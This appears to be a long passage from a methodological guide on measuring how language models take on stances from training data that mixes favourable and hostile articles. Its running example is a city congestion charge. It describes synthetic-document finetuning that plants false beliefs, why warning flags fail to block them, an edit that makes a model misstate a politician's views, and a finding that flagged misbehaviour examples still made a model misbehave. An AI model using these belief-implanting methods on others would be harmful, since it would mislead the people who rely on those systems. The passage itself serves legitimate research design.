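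Before training, the model's answers reflected belief in the claims 2.5 percent of the time on average. Training on the flagged documents raised this to 88.6 percent, almost as high as the 92.4 percent after training on the same documents without flags. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When the flagged documents were in the prompt instead of the training data, the figure was only 15.3 percent, so the model could understand the warnings when it was shown them directly.

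Next-token training partly explains this. In a 500-word article with a 50-word warning, most of the loss comes from the article, and the model lowers that loss by learning to predict text that asserts the claim. The warning varies little between documents, so it soon becomes easy to predict. But the loss doesn't force the model to accept the claim. In a further experiment on a smaller Qwen model, the researchers added chat examples that denied the claim to the training data. The resulting model predicted flagged documents equally well and still denied the claim. When the researchers removed the chat examples and continued training, belief quickly rose again. They conclude that the learning process is biased towards solutions in which the claim is true, but they don't settle where that bias comes from.

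Two changes to the documents reduced belief in the false claims. When the warnings also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, belief fell to 39.9 percent. When new documents put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0 percent for one of the two claims tested and 7 percent for the other, which was that an invented man called Brennan Holloway worked as a dentist. After training on many statements that he was not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open questions but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank.

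All these claims were factual, but the effect extends beyond facts in at least one model. Flagged examples of bad behaviour made Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehave about as much as unflagged ones did. The researcher should therefore expect a similar problem with opinions. Her hostile articles need to make their own case against the charge, with sentences such as "the fee takes £160 a month from a nurse on twenty night shifts". This is better than putting a warning on top of a favourable article, or writing "the charge would not make buses faster", which still links the charge with faster buses. Real opinion pieces often quote the other side at length to rebut it, so she should check how much of each hostile article restates the case for the charge.

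One of the researchers later described, in an online discussion, a training run on mixed documents. Half asserted a false claim and half denied it in the same sentence that mentioned it. For the more far-fetched claims, belief ended near 0 percent, whereas under frequency matching it would be nearer 50 percent. This was an informal recollection, and the result is not in the paper. The denials also agreed with what the model already knew, an advantage that neither side of the congestion charge question has to the same degree.

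### Equalising the two sides

Suppose the researcher has a pool of 1,000 favourable and 1,000 hostile articles. Before sampling from them, she compares the two groups, starting with length because it changes the mixing ratio. If favourable articles average 600 tokens and hostile ones 400, then 700 favourable articles contain 420,000 tokens and 300 hostile ones contain 120,000, so a 70/30 split by article is a 78/22 split by token. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they compared synthetic documents with real news articles, which were about twice as long, and they matched the two sets by token count.

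Style is harder to equalise, because a language model might write favourable articles as cheerful press releases and hostile ones as angry letters. The trained model could then associate "against" with anger and answer "for" whenever a question is worded politely. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in search systems that look for arguments on a particular side. Opposing texts in its training data differed in sentence structure and vocabulary, and a model could use those differences as a shortcut. The paper used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, to rewrite arguments so that they took the opposite stance in almost the same words. For example, "The charge would help local shops, because most customers come by bus" becomes "The charge would hurt local shops, because most customers come by car".

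Such twins are excellent controls, but a dataset of only twins would leave out arguments that only one side has. For example, the argument that the charge is unfair to night workers has no natural counterpart in the case for the charge. A reasonable compromise is to write some articles as twins and the rest from the same list of document types and ideas.

Technical vocabulary also needs to be balanced across the two stances. Slocum and colleagues found that replacing it with everyday language weakened models' belief in false facts on some tests, although the rewriting also made the documents more generic. If only the favourable articles cite traffic models and price elasticities, they may have an advantage unrelated to their number.

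Language models also repeat names. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found 439,000 occurrences of "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data, as they report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. If Sarah Chen mostly supports the congestion charge, her name becomes a cue for the favourable stance. The researchers reduced this repetition by putting randomly generated names into the prompts and adding a list of things the model should avoid.

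To compare the quality of favourable and hostile articles about the charge, the researcher can show people one of each and ask which is better argued, regardless of their own view on it. The raters should include supporters and opponents of the charge. A judge model is faster, but it may give higher marks to the side it already favours.

The number of distinct arguments in the training documents matters, though direct questions may not reveal its effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents about a false fact each time, but varied how many different prompts had generated them. Greater variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but greatly improved its use of the fact in related reasoning. If favourable articles draw on twelve arguments and hostile ones on three, the model's direct answers might look balanced while its advice on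 transport budgets favours the charge.

Suppose each side has ten arguments and each of 1,000 articles concentrates on one. In a 70/30 mixture, every favourable argument could appear in 70 articles and every hostile one in 30. The researcher could instead use seven favourable arguments and three hostile ones, each in 100 articles. The first version repeats the majority side's arguments more often, while the second repeats all arguments equally but gives the majority side more of them. A model might respond differently to the two versions, so the researcher has to choose one and report which she used.

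As a final check, the dataset's builder can train a simple classifier to guess an article's side from features that shouldn't matter, such as length, punctuation and personal names. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on articles it has not seen, the texts still contain an unintended cue.

### Setting the ratio and assigning sources

The researcher draws 700 favourable and 300 hostile articles at random from the pool and shuffles them. She should also build a reversed mixture, with 300 favourable and 700 hostile. If the model answered "for" 85 percent of the time after the 70/30 mixture and 55 percent after the 30/70 mixture, the articles would have moved its answers by 30 percentage points, while frequency matching predicts 40. The two results would average 70 percent, well above 50, which suggests that something other than the mixture tilts the model's answers towards the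 charge. With only the original mixture, she might have mistaken the 85 percent for an exaggerated response to the majority.

A thousand articles may be too few, since Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to instil a false fact in a model. Producing 40,000 documents cost them about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, so increasing the article counts to 7,000 and 3,000 would be cheap. Another option is to make several passes through a smaller set, which worked well for the more plausible facts, but repetition raises the risk that the model memorises individual articles.

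The researcher next decides who appears to have written the articles. If outlet A mostly supports the charge and outlet B is evenly split, as in the previous section, the model can use the outlet to separate contexts. If the researcher only wants to study the overall ratio, she assigns outlets at random, so that each publishes about 350 favourable and 150 hostile articles. The outlets' prestige may matter less than one would expect. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, or removed them, the strength of the model's belief barely changed. However, their documents all made the same false claim, so the model never had to choose between a reputable source and an obscure one.

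A researcher can put the outlet's name in a short header and exclude the header from the loss (masking). The model then isn't trained to predict the name but can use it to predict the article. The header must not reveal the stance. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used masked headers to state 1,025 false facts. Each header was followed by a document that treated the fact as true. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model accepted a fact only when the header was present. At the two higher rates, it also accepted the fact without the header.

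This is probably because a header stating the claim already makes the article predictable, so training has less effect on what the model says without the header. For the congestion charge, a header reading "an article in favour of the charge" could keep the favourable articles from influencing ordinary answers at all. The result also means that a training setting can determine whether a model ties a position to its context, so a researcher who finds context separation at one learning rate should try another before drawing conclusions about the articles.

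### Adding filler and checking the labels

A model trained only on articles about a congestion charge can start to bring up the charge in unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues found that their model tended to do this with a false fact unless they mixed their 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a masked tag. The Apollo researchers left out the tag and the web pages in some experiments because their models could recall a planted fact when asked but did not use it in later tasks.

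Filler is usually worth keeping in a conflicting-stance evaluation, because the aim is to measure how the model answers questions about the charge, not how often it brings the charge up. The researcher should remove filler pages about road pricing, because they would change the ratio, and use the same remaining pages for every model she compares.

Filler does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. The Apollo researchers report lower scores on general benchmarks after SDF, and one of their models, gpt-oss-120b, ended between 2 and 10 percent of its replies in gibberish. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, an 8-billion-parameter model's average truth score for ordinary true statements fell from 0.90 to 0.70 after training on documents claiming that mathematical results depend on location. A damaged model may contradict itself about the congestion charge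 only because it has become less reliable. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), which mixes synthetic documents with educational web text, checks for this damage by reporting scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests before and after training.

The researcher also has to confirm that each article takes the side she intended. A language model asked to oppose the charge may produce a balanced discussion with a mildly sceptical last line. If 30 of the 300 articles meant to oppose the charge actually support it, the true ratio is 73 to 27. She removes the intended labels and has a judge model classify every article as for, against or neutral. People then check a random sample and every article where the judge's label differs from the intended one.

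Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write most of the IdeoINST material and to classify the political leaning of models' answers. This is a weakness because the same assumptions about how conservatives sound may shape both the material and the classifications. To test for this, they compared GPT-4's classifications with those of three human annotators and two other language models, and found high agreement. A researcher working on road pricing would need to repeat the check, since a model that can classify answers as left or right in American politics may still misclassify arguments about transport.

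### Holding out questions and propositions

If the training articles include "Should the city introduce a congestion charge?" followed by an answer, asking the model that question afterwards partly tests memory. To avoid this, the researcher reserves some question formats for testing before writing the articles. For example, the articles might contain arguments and verdicts, while the tests use rating scales, multiple-choice questions and requests for advice. The researcher also reserves the formats used in belief-depth tests, which challenge a position or look for its effects in other tasks.

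*What happens when you train models on false facts* sorts its test statements by their relation to the planted claim. Adapted to the congestion charge, the categories give her four kinds of statement:

- The original proposition: "The city should introduce a congestion charge."
- A consequence: "The city should install number-plate cameras on roads into the centre."
- The negation of the consequence: "The city should not install number-plate cameras on roads into the centre."
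- An unrelated control: "The city's libraries should open on Sundays."

A model that agrees with both the statement about the cameras and its negation has probably just become more agreeable. The control statement shows whether training changed the model's answers about the city in general.

She also holds out whole propositions, because training on one issue can change answers about another. IdeoINST showed this in 2024 with models that are now old. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 instruction-response pairs at a time, all from one topic and one side. Before training, they removed instructions that touched on any of the other five topics. They scored answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

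Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning responses about race raised its score on race from −0.82 to 0.69 and its score on science from −0.52 to 0.34, although the training data included nothing on science. Llama-2-7B shifted less consistently across topics. Right-leaning responses about immigration moved its answers on race 0.64 points to the right but its answers on crime and guns 0.20 points to the left. Shifts to the right were generally larger than shifts to the left, partly because both models started on the left of most topics and had little room to move further left. As few as 100 training pairs produced robust shifts, and the effect persisted when slanted examples made up only 2 percent of the training data.

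A newer experiment, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, trained models on liberal and conservative conversations. The resulting shift was weaker on questions less related to the training material, but it still affected a downstream task that measured gender bias. The researcher can look for both patterns by holding out propositions that vary in how closely they relate to road pricing, such as higher parking fees, a tax on sugary drinks and a longer school day.

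Spillover also complicates the training set. If a researcher trains one model on 40 propositions and most of the articles on each one favour the left-wing position, the articles on rent control may push the model towards supporting the congestion charge. A simple remedy is to have most articles favour the left on 20 propositions and the right on the other 20. If she has the resources, she can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each proposition.

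### The comparison models

Suppose the model trained on the 70/30 mixture answers "for" 80 percent of the time. This result could have several explanations, which the researcher can separate by training other copies of the same starting model, all with the same filler.

| Model | Articles on the charge | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable one-sided arm | 1,000 for | The favourable articles are too weak to affect the model |
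| Hostile one-sided arm | 1,000 against | The hostile articles are too weak to affect the model |
| Mixed arm | 700 for and 300 against, with outlets A and B in their original pattern | None by itself; this is the model under test |
| Shuffled-source arm | The same 1,000, with outlet names reassigned at random | An outlet's name affects answers whatever the outlet published |
| Filler-only arm | None, with extra filler in their place | Any further training would have changed the answers |

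The one-sided arms show how far each set of articles can move the model. Suppose the model supported the charge in 75 percent of its answers before training, and that support rises to 95 percent in the favourable arm but falls only to 70 percent in the hostile arm. The hostile articles have hardly any effect even on their own. The mixed arm's 80 percent is therefore little evidence of how models resolve disagreement, and the researcher should improve the hostile articles.

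IdeoINST's main fine-tuning experiments each use data from only one political side, so they show how easily a model's politics can shift but not what happens when the training data includes both sides.

A one-sided arm has two sensible sizes. With 1,000 favourable articles, it has as much text about the charge as the mixed arm. With 700, it differs from the mixed arm only in lacking the 300 hostile articles, so comparing the two arms shows the effect of adding those articles. Pham and colleagues took the second approach with their invented biographies. Ideally, the researcher trains arms of both sizes.

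The filler-only arm is used to detect side effects of training. Assistants that decline to give opinions may become more willing to give them after any training on ordinary web text, since web text rarely contains refusals. If this arm also moves from mostly hedging to mostly "for", the articles did not cause the change. The arm needs extra filler in place of the articles so that it trains for as long as the other arms.

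The shuffled-source arm helps explain why the mixed arm's answers differ by outlet. Suppose the mixed arm supports the charge in 90 percent of answers when the prompt names outlet A and 50 percent when it names outlet B. If the shuffled arm supports it in about 70 percent for both, the mixed arm learned the difference from what each outlet published. If the shuffled arm shows the same gap, the names themselves are responsible. A name like "The Motorist's Gazette" might prompt answers hostile to the charge because of associations from pretraining, which is a good reason to give invented outlets bland names.

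Finally, the researcher repeats each arm with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the articles. Three runs of the mixed arm might give 71, 80 and 86 percent, in which case a five-point difference between two arms would be weak evidence of a real effect. She should draw a fresh sample of 700 and 300 articles for each seed, so that the variation between runs includes the effect of which articles she picked as well as chance in training. Five arms with five seeds make 25 training runs for a single mixing ratio, and the mirror-image mixture adds more.

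## Measuring whether stated positions agree across wordings

When the researcher asks her trained models about the charge, the wording of her question can change the answer. Suppose a model trained on the 70/30 mixture answers "for" to four wordings and "against" to a fifth. The model may have no settled position, the fifth wording may mean something slightly different, or the software may have sampled an unlikely word by chance. To distinguish these explanations, she needs a way of asking, a definition of agreement and a score.

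### Four ways to elicit a stance

The simplest format is a forced choice, such as "Should the city introduce a congestion charge? Answer A for yes or B for no." The answers are easy to count, but a model that would otherwise hedge has to pick a side, and its choice may depend partly on which option comes first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between economic options and found that this position bias was concentrated where the two options were close in value. If stances behave the same way, forced choice is least reliable when a model favors neither side, as may happen after training on a 50/50 dataset.

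Adding an option to a multiple-choice question can show how much the format constrains the model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models choose in scenarios about nuclear weapons, reran a tenth of its scenarios with "None of the above" added and invited the model to propose its own answer. When models rejected the list, human coders could match most of their proposals to an option already on it. When models picked a listed option, it matched their usual choice 77 percent of the time.

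A rating scale, such as one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), can record weak opinions, but a 3 is ambiguous. It may reflect indifference, a judgment that the arguments are balanced, or avoidance of the question. Averaging hides further differences, because a model that always answers 3 has the same mean as one that answers 1 and 5 equally often.

Open questions come closest to ordinary use. The model writes a paragraph, and a judge model labels it as for, against or neutral. The typical error is a wrong label, especially when the paragraph is cautious or drifts off topic. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models respond to politicians' social media posts and used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, as the judge. Human checkers found 31 of 35 labels correct for direct replies and 28 of 35 for comments written to accompany a shared post.

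Finally, the researcher can skip the written answer and read the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. This avoids sampling noise and shows how close the choice was. But the most likely next token may not match what the model would go on to write. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used this method. It also cites *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which reported that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. Suppose a model gives "A" 3 percent, "B" 1 percent and "As", the start of "As an AI", most of the rest. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 100 percent would show 75 percent support for the charge, even though the model would nearly always decline to answer.

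### What should agree with what

The researcher converts each answer into a stance before comparing the answers for several kinds of consistency. For example, answering "yes" to "Should the city keep its roads free to use?" is a stance against a road charge.

- Paraphrase consistency compares questions with the same meaning, such as "Should the city introduce a congestion charge?" and "Do you think the city ought to bring in a congestion charge?"
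- Topic consistency compares related questions, such as whether the charge is fair and whether the council should vote for it.
- Order consistency compares answers to the same question with the options reversed.
- Negation consistency compares a statement with its opposite. A model that agrees that the city should introduce the charge ought to disagree that it should not.
- Repeat consistency compares several answers to exactly the same prompt.

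Disagreement on related questions is weaker evidence of a contradiction than disagreement on paraphrases. Moore and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes euthanasia morally but not legally. Similarly, a model could call the charge unfair to night workers and still recommend it because of the cleaner air.

Order effects need to be tested on each question, because totals across questions can mislead. In the arms-control scenarios of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, one Llama model chose the second-listed option 65 percent of the time. The paper suggests that the models were nearly always choosing the same policy, which happened to be listed second more often, rather than favoring the second position. Asking each question in both orders distinguishes these explanations.

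Negated statements can reveal when a model says "yes" to everything. Such a model is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but contradicts itself by agreeing with both a statement and its negation. Osman and colleagues may have observed this behavior in DictaLM, an Israeli model that never showed a consistent stance against posts from any political group they report on, including groups that oppose each other.

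Repeated answers to the same prompt give the baseline for all the other comparisons. If they agree 60 percent of the time, and answers to different paraphrases also agree 60 percent of the time, changing the wording has no visible effect. If repeats agree 98 percent of the time and paraphrases only 60, the wording has a large effect. This comparison needs a temperature above zero so that repeats can differ.

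### Two scores for the same answers

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that take the same stance. For n answers, of which n_s take stance s,

agreement = Σ n_s(n_s − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over the stances. Four answers of "for" and one of "against" give (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4), or 60 percent. This is close to the 58 percent expected of a model that matches a 70/30 split, so the score alone cannot reveal whether the fifth wording caused the odd answer.

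Moore and colleagues use a divergence, which can take account of how strongly the model leans. It starts from the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between two sets of probabilities P and P′. With M as their average,

JS(P, P′) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(P′, M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier. To compare more than two answers, they find the centroid C, the set of probabilities with the lowest average JS divergence from all the answers. The inconsistency score is the average distance from the centroid:

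D = (1/n) Σ √JS(C, P_i).

A score of 0 means all the answers are identical. The formula printed in the paper has no square root, but the maximum scores given there, about 0.46 with two possible stances and 0.56 with three, are correct only if you take the square root and use natural logarithms. The example below does both.

Consider two invented models and five wordings. Each model gives whichever answer it considers more likely.

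| Wording | Model A: probability of "for" | Model A's answer | Model B: probability of "for" | Model B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the city introduce a congestion charge? | 90% | For | 52% | For |
| Do you think the city ought to bring in a congestion charge? | 80% | For | 51% | For |
| Is it right for the city to introduce a congestion charge? | 80% | For | 53% | For |
| Would you support the city introducing a congestion charge? | 70% | For | 49% | Against |
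| Should drivers have to pay a congestion charge in the city? | 40% | Against | 48% | Against |

The divergence can use either the final answers, with each "for" counted as 100 percent, or the probabilities behind them. For model A's final answers, the centroid is about 94 percent "for". The four "for" answers are each 0.14 from the centroid and the "against" answer is 0.76 from it, so the average distance is 0.27. With the probabilities, the centroid is 73 percent "for", the five distances are 0.15, 0.06, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.24, and the average is 0.11.

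| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement (higher is more consistent) | 60% | 40% |
| Divergence of the final answers (lower is more consistent) | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Divergence of the probabilities (lower is more consistent) | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Model B's final answers are close to the maximum inconsistency, even though its probabilities barely change between wordings. The probabilities are so near 50 percent that tiny changes flip the answer. A low divergence between the probabilities for different wordings may therefore mean that a model has a steady position or that it has hardly any position, so the researcher has to report the average level of support as well.

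### What Moore and colleagues found in 2024

Moore and colleagues applied this score to older models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, counting translations, with about four questions per topic and five paraphrases of each question. GPT-4 also labelled each topic as controversial or not. For the United States, for example, it labelled euthanasia as controversial and national parks as uncontroversial. The researchers measured consistency across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and languages (covered in a later section).

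The researchers also asked people the controversial American questions. In one group, 84 people each answered several related questions about a single topic. In another, 81 people each answered every paraphrase of one question per topic. The researchers scored each person separately and then averaged the scores, so disagreement between people did not count as inconsistency.

On related questions, the average score was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The paper concludes that large models are at least as consistent as people. But it scores people on their final answers, because nobody can observe a person's probabilities, and scores models on token probabilities. In the worked example, that difference alone changed model A's score from 0.27 to 0.11. A fairer test would also score the models on their final answers.

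Models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while for GPT-4o the gap was only about 17 percent. Within the controversial American topics, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) describes an earlier survey of models, from May 2023, with similar results. Most models gave the common-sense answer to clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and divided their answers on ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. A few large commercial models had clear preferences even in the ambiguous cases.

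Part of the gap on related questions could come from how the questions were written. In the American set, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94 percent of the uncontroversial questions but only 65 percent of the controversial ones. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore look more consistent on national parks than on euthanasia. This tendency can't explain why models were also less consistent across paraphrases of controversial questions, since "yes" means the same thing in each paraphrase.

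Base models were generally more consistent than the chat models made from them, and their scores varied less between topics. On related questions, the Llama 3 base model averaged 0.12, with every topic between 0.07 and 0.20. Moore and colleagues could not determine the cause because the fine-tuning data were not public. One possible explanation is that the base models, like model B in the table, had probabilities near the middle on every topic. Preference training pushes probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent, as the earlier calculations showed, so any remaining disagreement between wordings produces a larger divergence.

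### Newer studies of political questions

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues using five prompting techniques. The researchers asked the question directly, added an argument against the model's first stance, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question, and translated it. They wrote three variants of each prompt and took the majority stance. Models kept the same stance under all five techniques in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55 percent). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

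Those totals combine the effect of wording with resistance to argument, which the next section covers. The direct questions isolate the effect of wording better. In 42 of the 216 combinations, about 19 percent, at least one of the three paraphrases produced the opposite stance. These cases were concentrated in a few disputes. Eight of the nine models changed stance on which side was justified in Kashmir, while none did on equal rights for women.

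Even 19 percent may overstate the effect of wording. The researchers asked each model each paraphrase only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so some of the differences may be sampling noise. A model that answers "for" 90 percent of the time on every wording will give the same answer to three wordings only 73 percent of the time.

Not all of the reversed questions are opposites of the originals. "Was Russia justified to start a military campaign?" and "Was Russia unjustified to start a military campaign?" are opposites, but the study also reversed "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" into "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and someone who supports a two-state solution can answer "yes" to both without contradiction.

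To move away from questionnaires, Osman and colleagues collected politicians' posts on X, translated them into English and selected 100 from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each of 23 countries, 4,600 in total. For each post, the model first identified the stance and then gave its own. They used five multiple-choice prompts, about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support, and two open prompts, one for a reply and one for a comment. They counted a model's stance on a post as consistent only if at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, none took the opposite side, and the open answers fitted too.

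Many answers failed this filter. The researchers examined 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. In 73 percent of them, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. Among those cases, the multiple-choice stance matched the direct reply 60 percent of the time, and all three methods matched 49 percent of the time. Changing the format therefore changed the stance more often than changing a word such as "agree" to "support".

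GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, also had few stable positions on posts from Russia's ruling party, consistently supporting 4 of the 100 and opposing 17. Most of the other 79 presumably failed the filter, since, according to the paper, few neutral or uncertain answers were consistent across methods.

Consistency mostly did not rise with model size. The researchers compared models of different sizes within four families, using only the multiple-choice prompts so that judge errors could not affect the result.

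| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |

Only the DeepSeek models improved at every step. The largest model in the comparison has 14 billion parameters, whereas Moore and colleagues' favourable verdict applies only to models with at least 34 billion, so the results don't conflict. Neither shows how consistent the largest models of 2026 are.

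Posts are also harder to interpret than survey questions. Two annotators examined 90 assessments of 30 posts on which the methods disagreed, and found only three wrong labels from the judge. Of the assessments, 22 expressed weak agreement or disagreement, nine stated that the post gave too little information, and ten addressed a side issue. A researcher who sees only the final labels would interpret many of these cases as changes in the model's position.

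### Dilemmas without a party line

A model can answer many political questions by following a general left-wing or right-wing pattern, which is a drawback when measuring its stances on single issues. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses policy disputes that divide people within the same political camp. Examples include sex work, which Germany regulates while Sweden punishes the buyers, and nuclear power, where Germany has closed its plants while France still runs its own. Road pricing would also fit the design well.

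Models rate their preference between two policies on a five-point scale. They can favour either one, strongly or weakly, or declare indifference, but they can't support both. Nikolaev reports that both large and small models rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent. When they did take stances, the models agreed with each other to a remarkable degree.

When a scale runs between two policies, their order is arbitrary. If a model leans towards whichever comes last, its answer is easy to mistake for an opinion. Suppose 1 means strong support for the first policy and 5 means strong support for the last. A researcher lists "introduce the road charge" first and "keep the roads free" last, and the model answers 4, which is weak opposition to the charge. She swaps the policies and the model answers 4 again, which is now weak support. Either answer alone would suggest a mild stance, and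 averaging the two stances would suggest indifference. She has to compare the answers to see that the model favoured whichever policy came last.

### Asking for each side in turn

VAL-Bench makes the pressure on the model much stronger by asking it to defend both sides. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, used a language model to extract 114,745 pairs of prompts from sections of Wikipedia about controversies. For the congestion charge, one prompt might begin "Explain why you believe the charge would benefit the city" and the other "Explain why you believe the charge would harm the city". The model receives each prompt separately. A judge model then scores the two responses from −2 (complete disagreement with each other) to 2 (complete agreement). The main score, Pairwise Alignment Consistency or PAC, rescales the average to run from 0 to 100:

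PAC = 100 × (average score + 2)/4.

A model that argues whatever the prompt asks scores near 0, and one that holds the same view in both responses scores near 100. Among models of 2024 and 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, Qwen3-235B 43, GPT-4o 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 19. A base model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored lowest, at 7. Letting models reason before answering raised Qwen3-235B's score from 43 to 57 but did not change Claude Sonnet 4's.

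These scores partly measure how readily a model follows instructions. "Explain why you believe" presupposes a belief, and a model can treat the prompt as a persuasive writing exercise. A student who argues both sides in a debating club isn't contradicting herself. Similarly, a model with a low PAC score might still answer "for" to every neutral wording of the question. The result is most useful for predicting how models respond when users build their own opinion into a question.

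How refusals are scored also affects PAC. A pair receives the full 2 points if the model refuses both prompts and 0, halfway up the scale, if it refuses one. Gupta and colleagues say that refusals drive much of the variation between models, but their published refusal rates suggest that the scoring rule itself explains little of the largest gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused both prompts in 15 percent of pairs and one prompt in 30 percent, yet removing those pairs raises its score only from 69 to about 71. The same calculation gives 69 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 25 for GPT-4o, which hardly ever refused.

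Claude Sonnet 4 also answered both prompts in 15 percent of pairs by saying it lacked information, and the judge may have scored those pairs as agreement. Even if all these pairs received full marks, removing them would leave the model's score at about 63, far above GPT-4o's.

### Consistency with a group of people

Another well-known score, also called consistency, measures whether a model's answers match the same demographic group across topics, rather than whether they agree across wordings. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to questions from Pew's American surveys with those of demographic groups, such as Democrats, Republicans or people with high incomes. They first found the group whose answers each model matched best overall. The consistency score is the share of topics on which that group is also the best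 match.

Suppose a model matches Democrats best overall and on 15 of 20 topics, giving it a score of 75 percent. It could get this score even if its answers changed with every paraphrase, because the calculation never compares two wordings of a question. A model that supports both congestion charges and looser gun laws under every wording could still score low, because no single group holds that combination of views. The score shows whether a model's opinions resemble one group's across topics. Researchers would need a separate test to learn whether its answers about congestion charges agree across wordings.

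### When the score changes but the stance does not

Refusals can change a consistency score even if every expressed stance stays the same. Suppose the researcher collects ten answers, of which five support the charge, one opposes it and four are refusals. Pairwise agreement is 67 percent if she drops the refusals, 36 percent if she counts refusing as a third stance, and 62 percent if she follows the VAL-Bench approach, which gives a pair full marks for two refusals and half marks for one. She needs to choose a rule before seeing the results and report the refusal rate separately, since a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score under the last two rules and no score under the first.

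Neutral answers can also make a model look less consistent. Osman and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's multiple-choice answers agreed 60.8 percent of the time in the base model and 49.5 percent after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1 to 22.1 percent. When the researchers removed "neutral" and "not sure" answers, agreement was 67.8 percent before tuning and 68.2 percent after it. Tuning had made the model switch more often between taking a side and answering neutrally, without making it switch sides more often.

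This may also explain some of the difference between base and chat models in other research, but probably not in the work of Moore and colleagues, who found no significant change when they added an option to abstain. But if neutral answers are dropped, a model that answers "for" twice and "neutral" eight times would count as perfectly consistent based on only two answers.

Judge errors usually lower the score of a consistent model. If the judge mislabels one answer in five at random, two answers that take the same side receive the same label only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and two answers on opposite sides receive the same label 32 percent of the time. The errors therefore move all scores towards the middle, and a true difference of 20 percentage points between two models is measured as about 7. VAL-Bench shows the same effect in practice. On pairs of responses written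 to agree, the judge gave a PAC of 82 and human annotators gave 99. On pairs written to conflict, the judge gave 8 and the annotators gave 3.

Systematic errors can instead raise the score. If the judge labels every hedge as "for", a model that alternates between support and hedging appears to support the charge every time. Agreement among judges gives only limited protection. Moore and colleagues found substantial agreement among three judge models but warned that all three might miss the same features. In the 2026 work on 24 issues, people checked 60 labels and found 58 correct, but a sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy of about 89 to 99 percent. For the congestion charge, the researcher should have people label a few hundred answers drawn from every arm, because a judge that labels confident answers accurately may do much worse on the hedged answers of the mixed arm.

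## Testing whether a position survives argument and guides other answers

A model can answer "for" to every wording of the congestion-charge question and still leave the charge out when it drafts a transport budget. Next-token training on favourable articles teaches the model to predict those articles, which doesn't require it to use their conclusion in calculations or advice that the articles don't contain. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) used consistent answers to direct questions as a working definition of belief in older models, but warned that such questions give only a narrow view and that the consistency may not extend to other contexts.

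In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered two small models from 2024 so that the models would attribute the wrong opinion to a politician. The edits targeted factual claims about who holds which view, not the models' own opinions. One altered model stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then described her work for gun control. After a different kind of edit, Llama 3.1 8B chose the new opinion in 61 percent of multiple-choice questions, but in only 1 percent when it had to analyse the evidence first. Part of that drop reflects stricter marking, because answers that followed an analysis counted only if the analysis cited sources that supported them.

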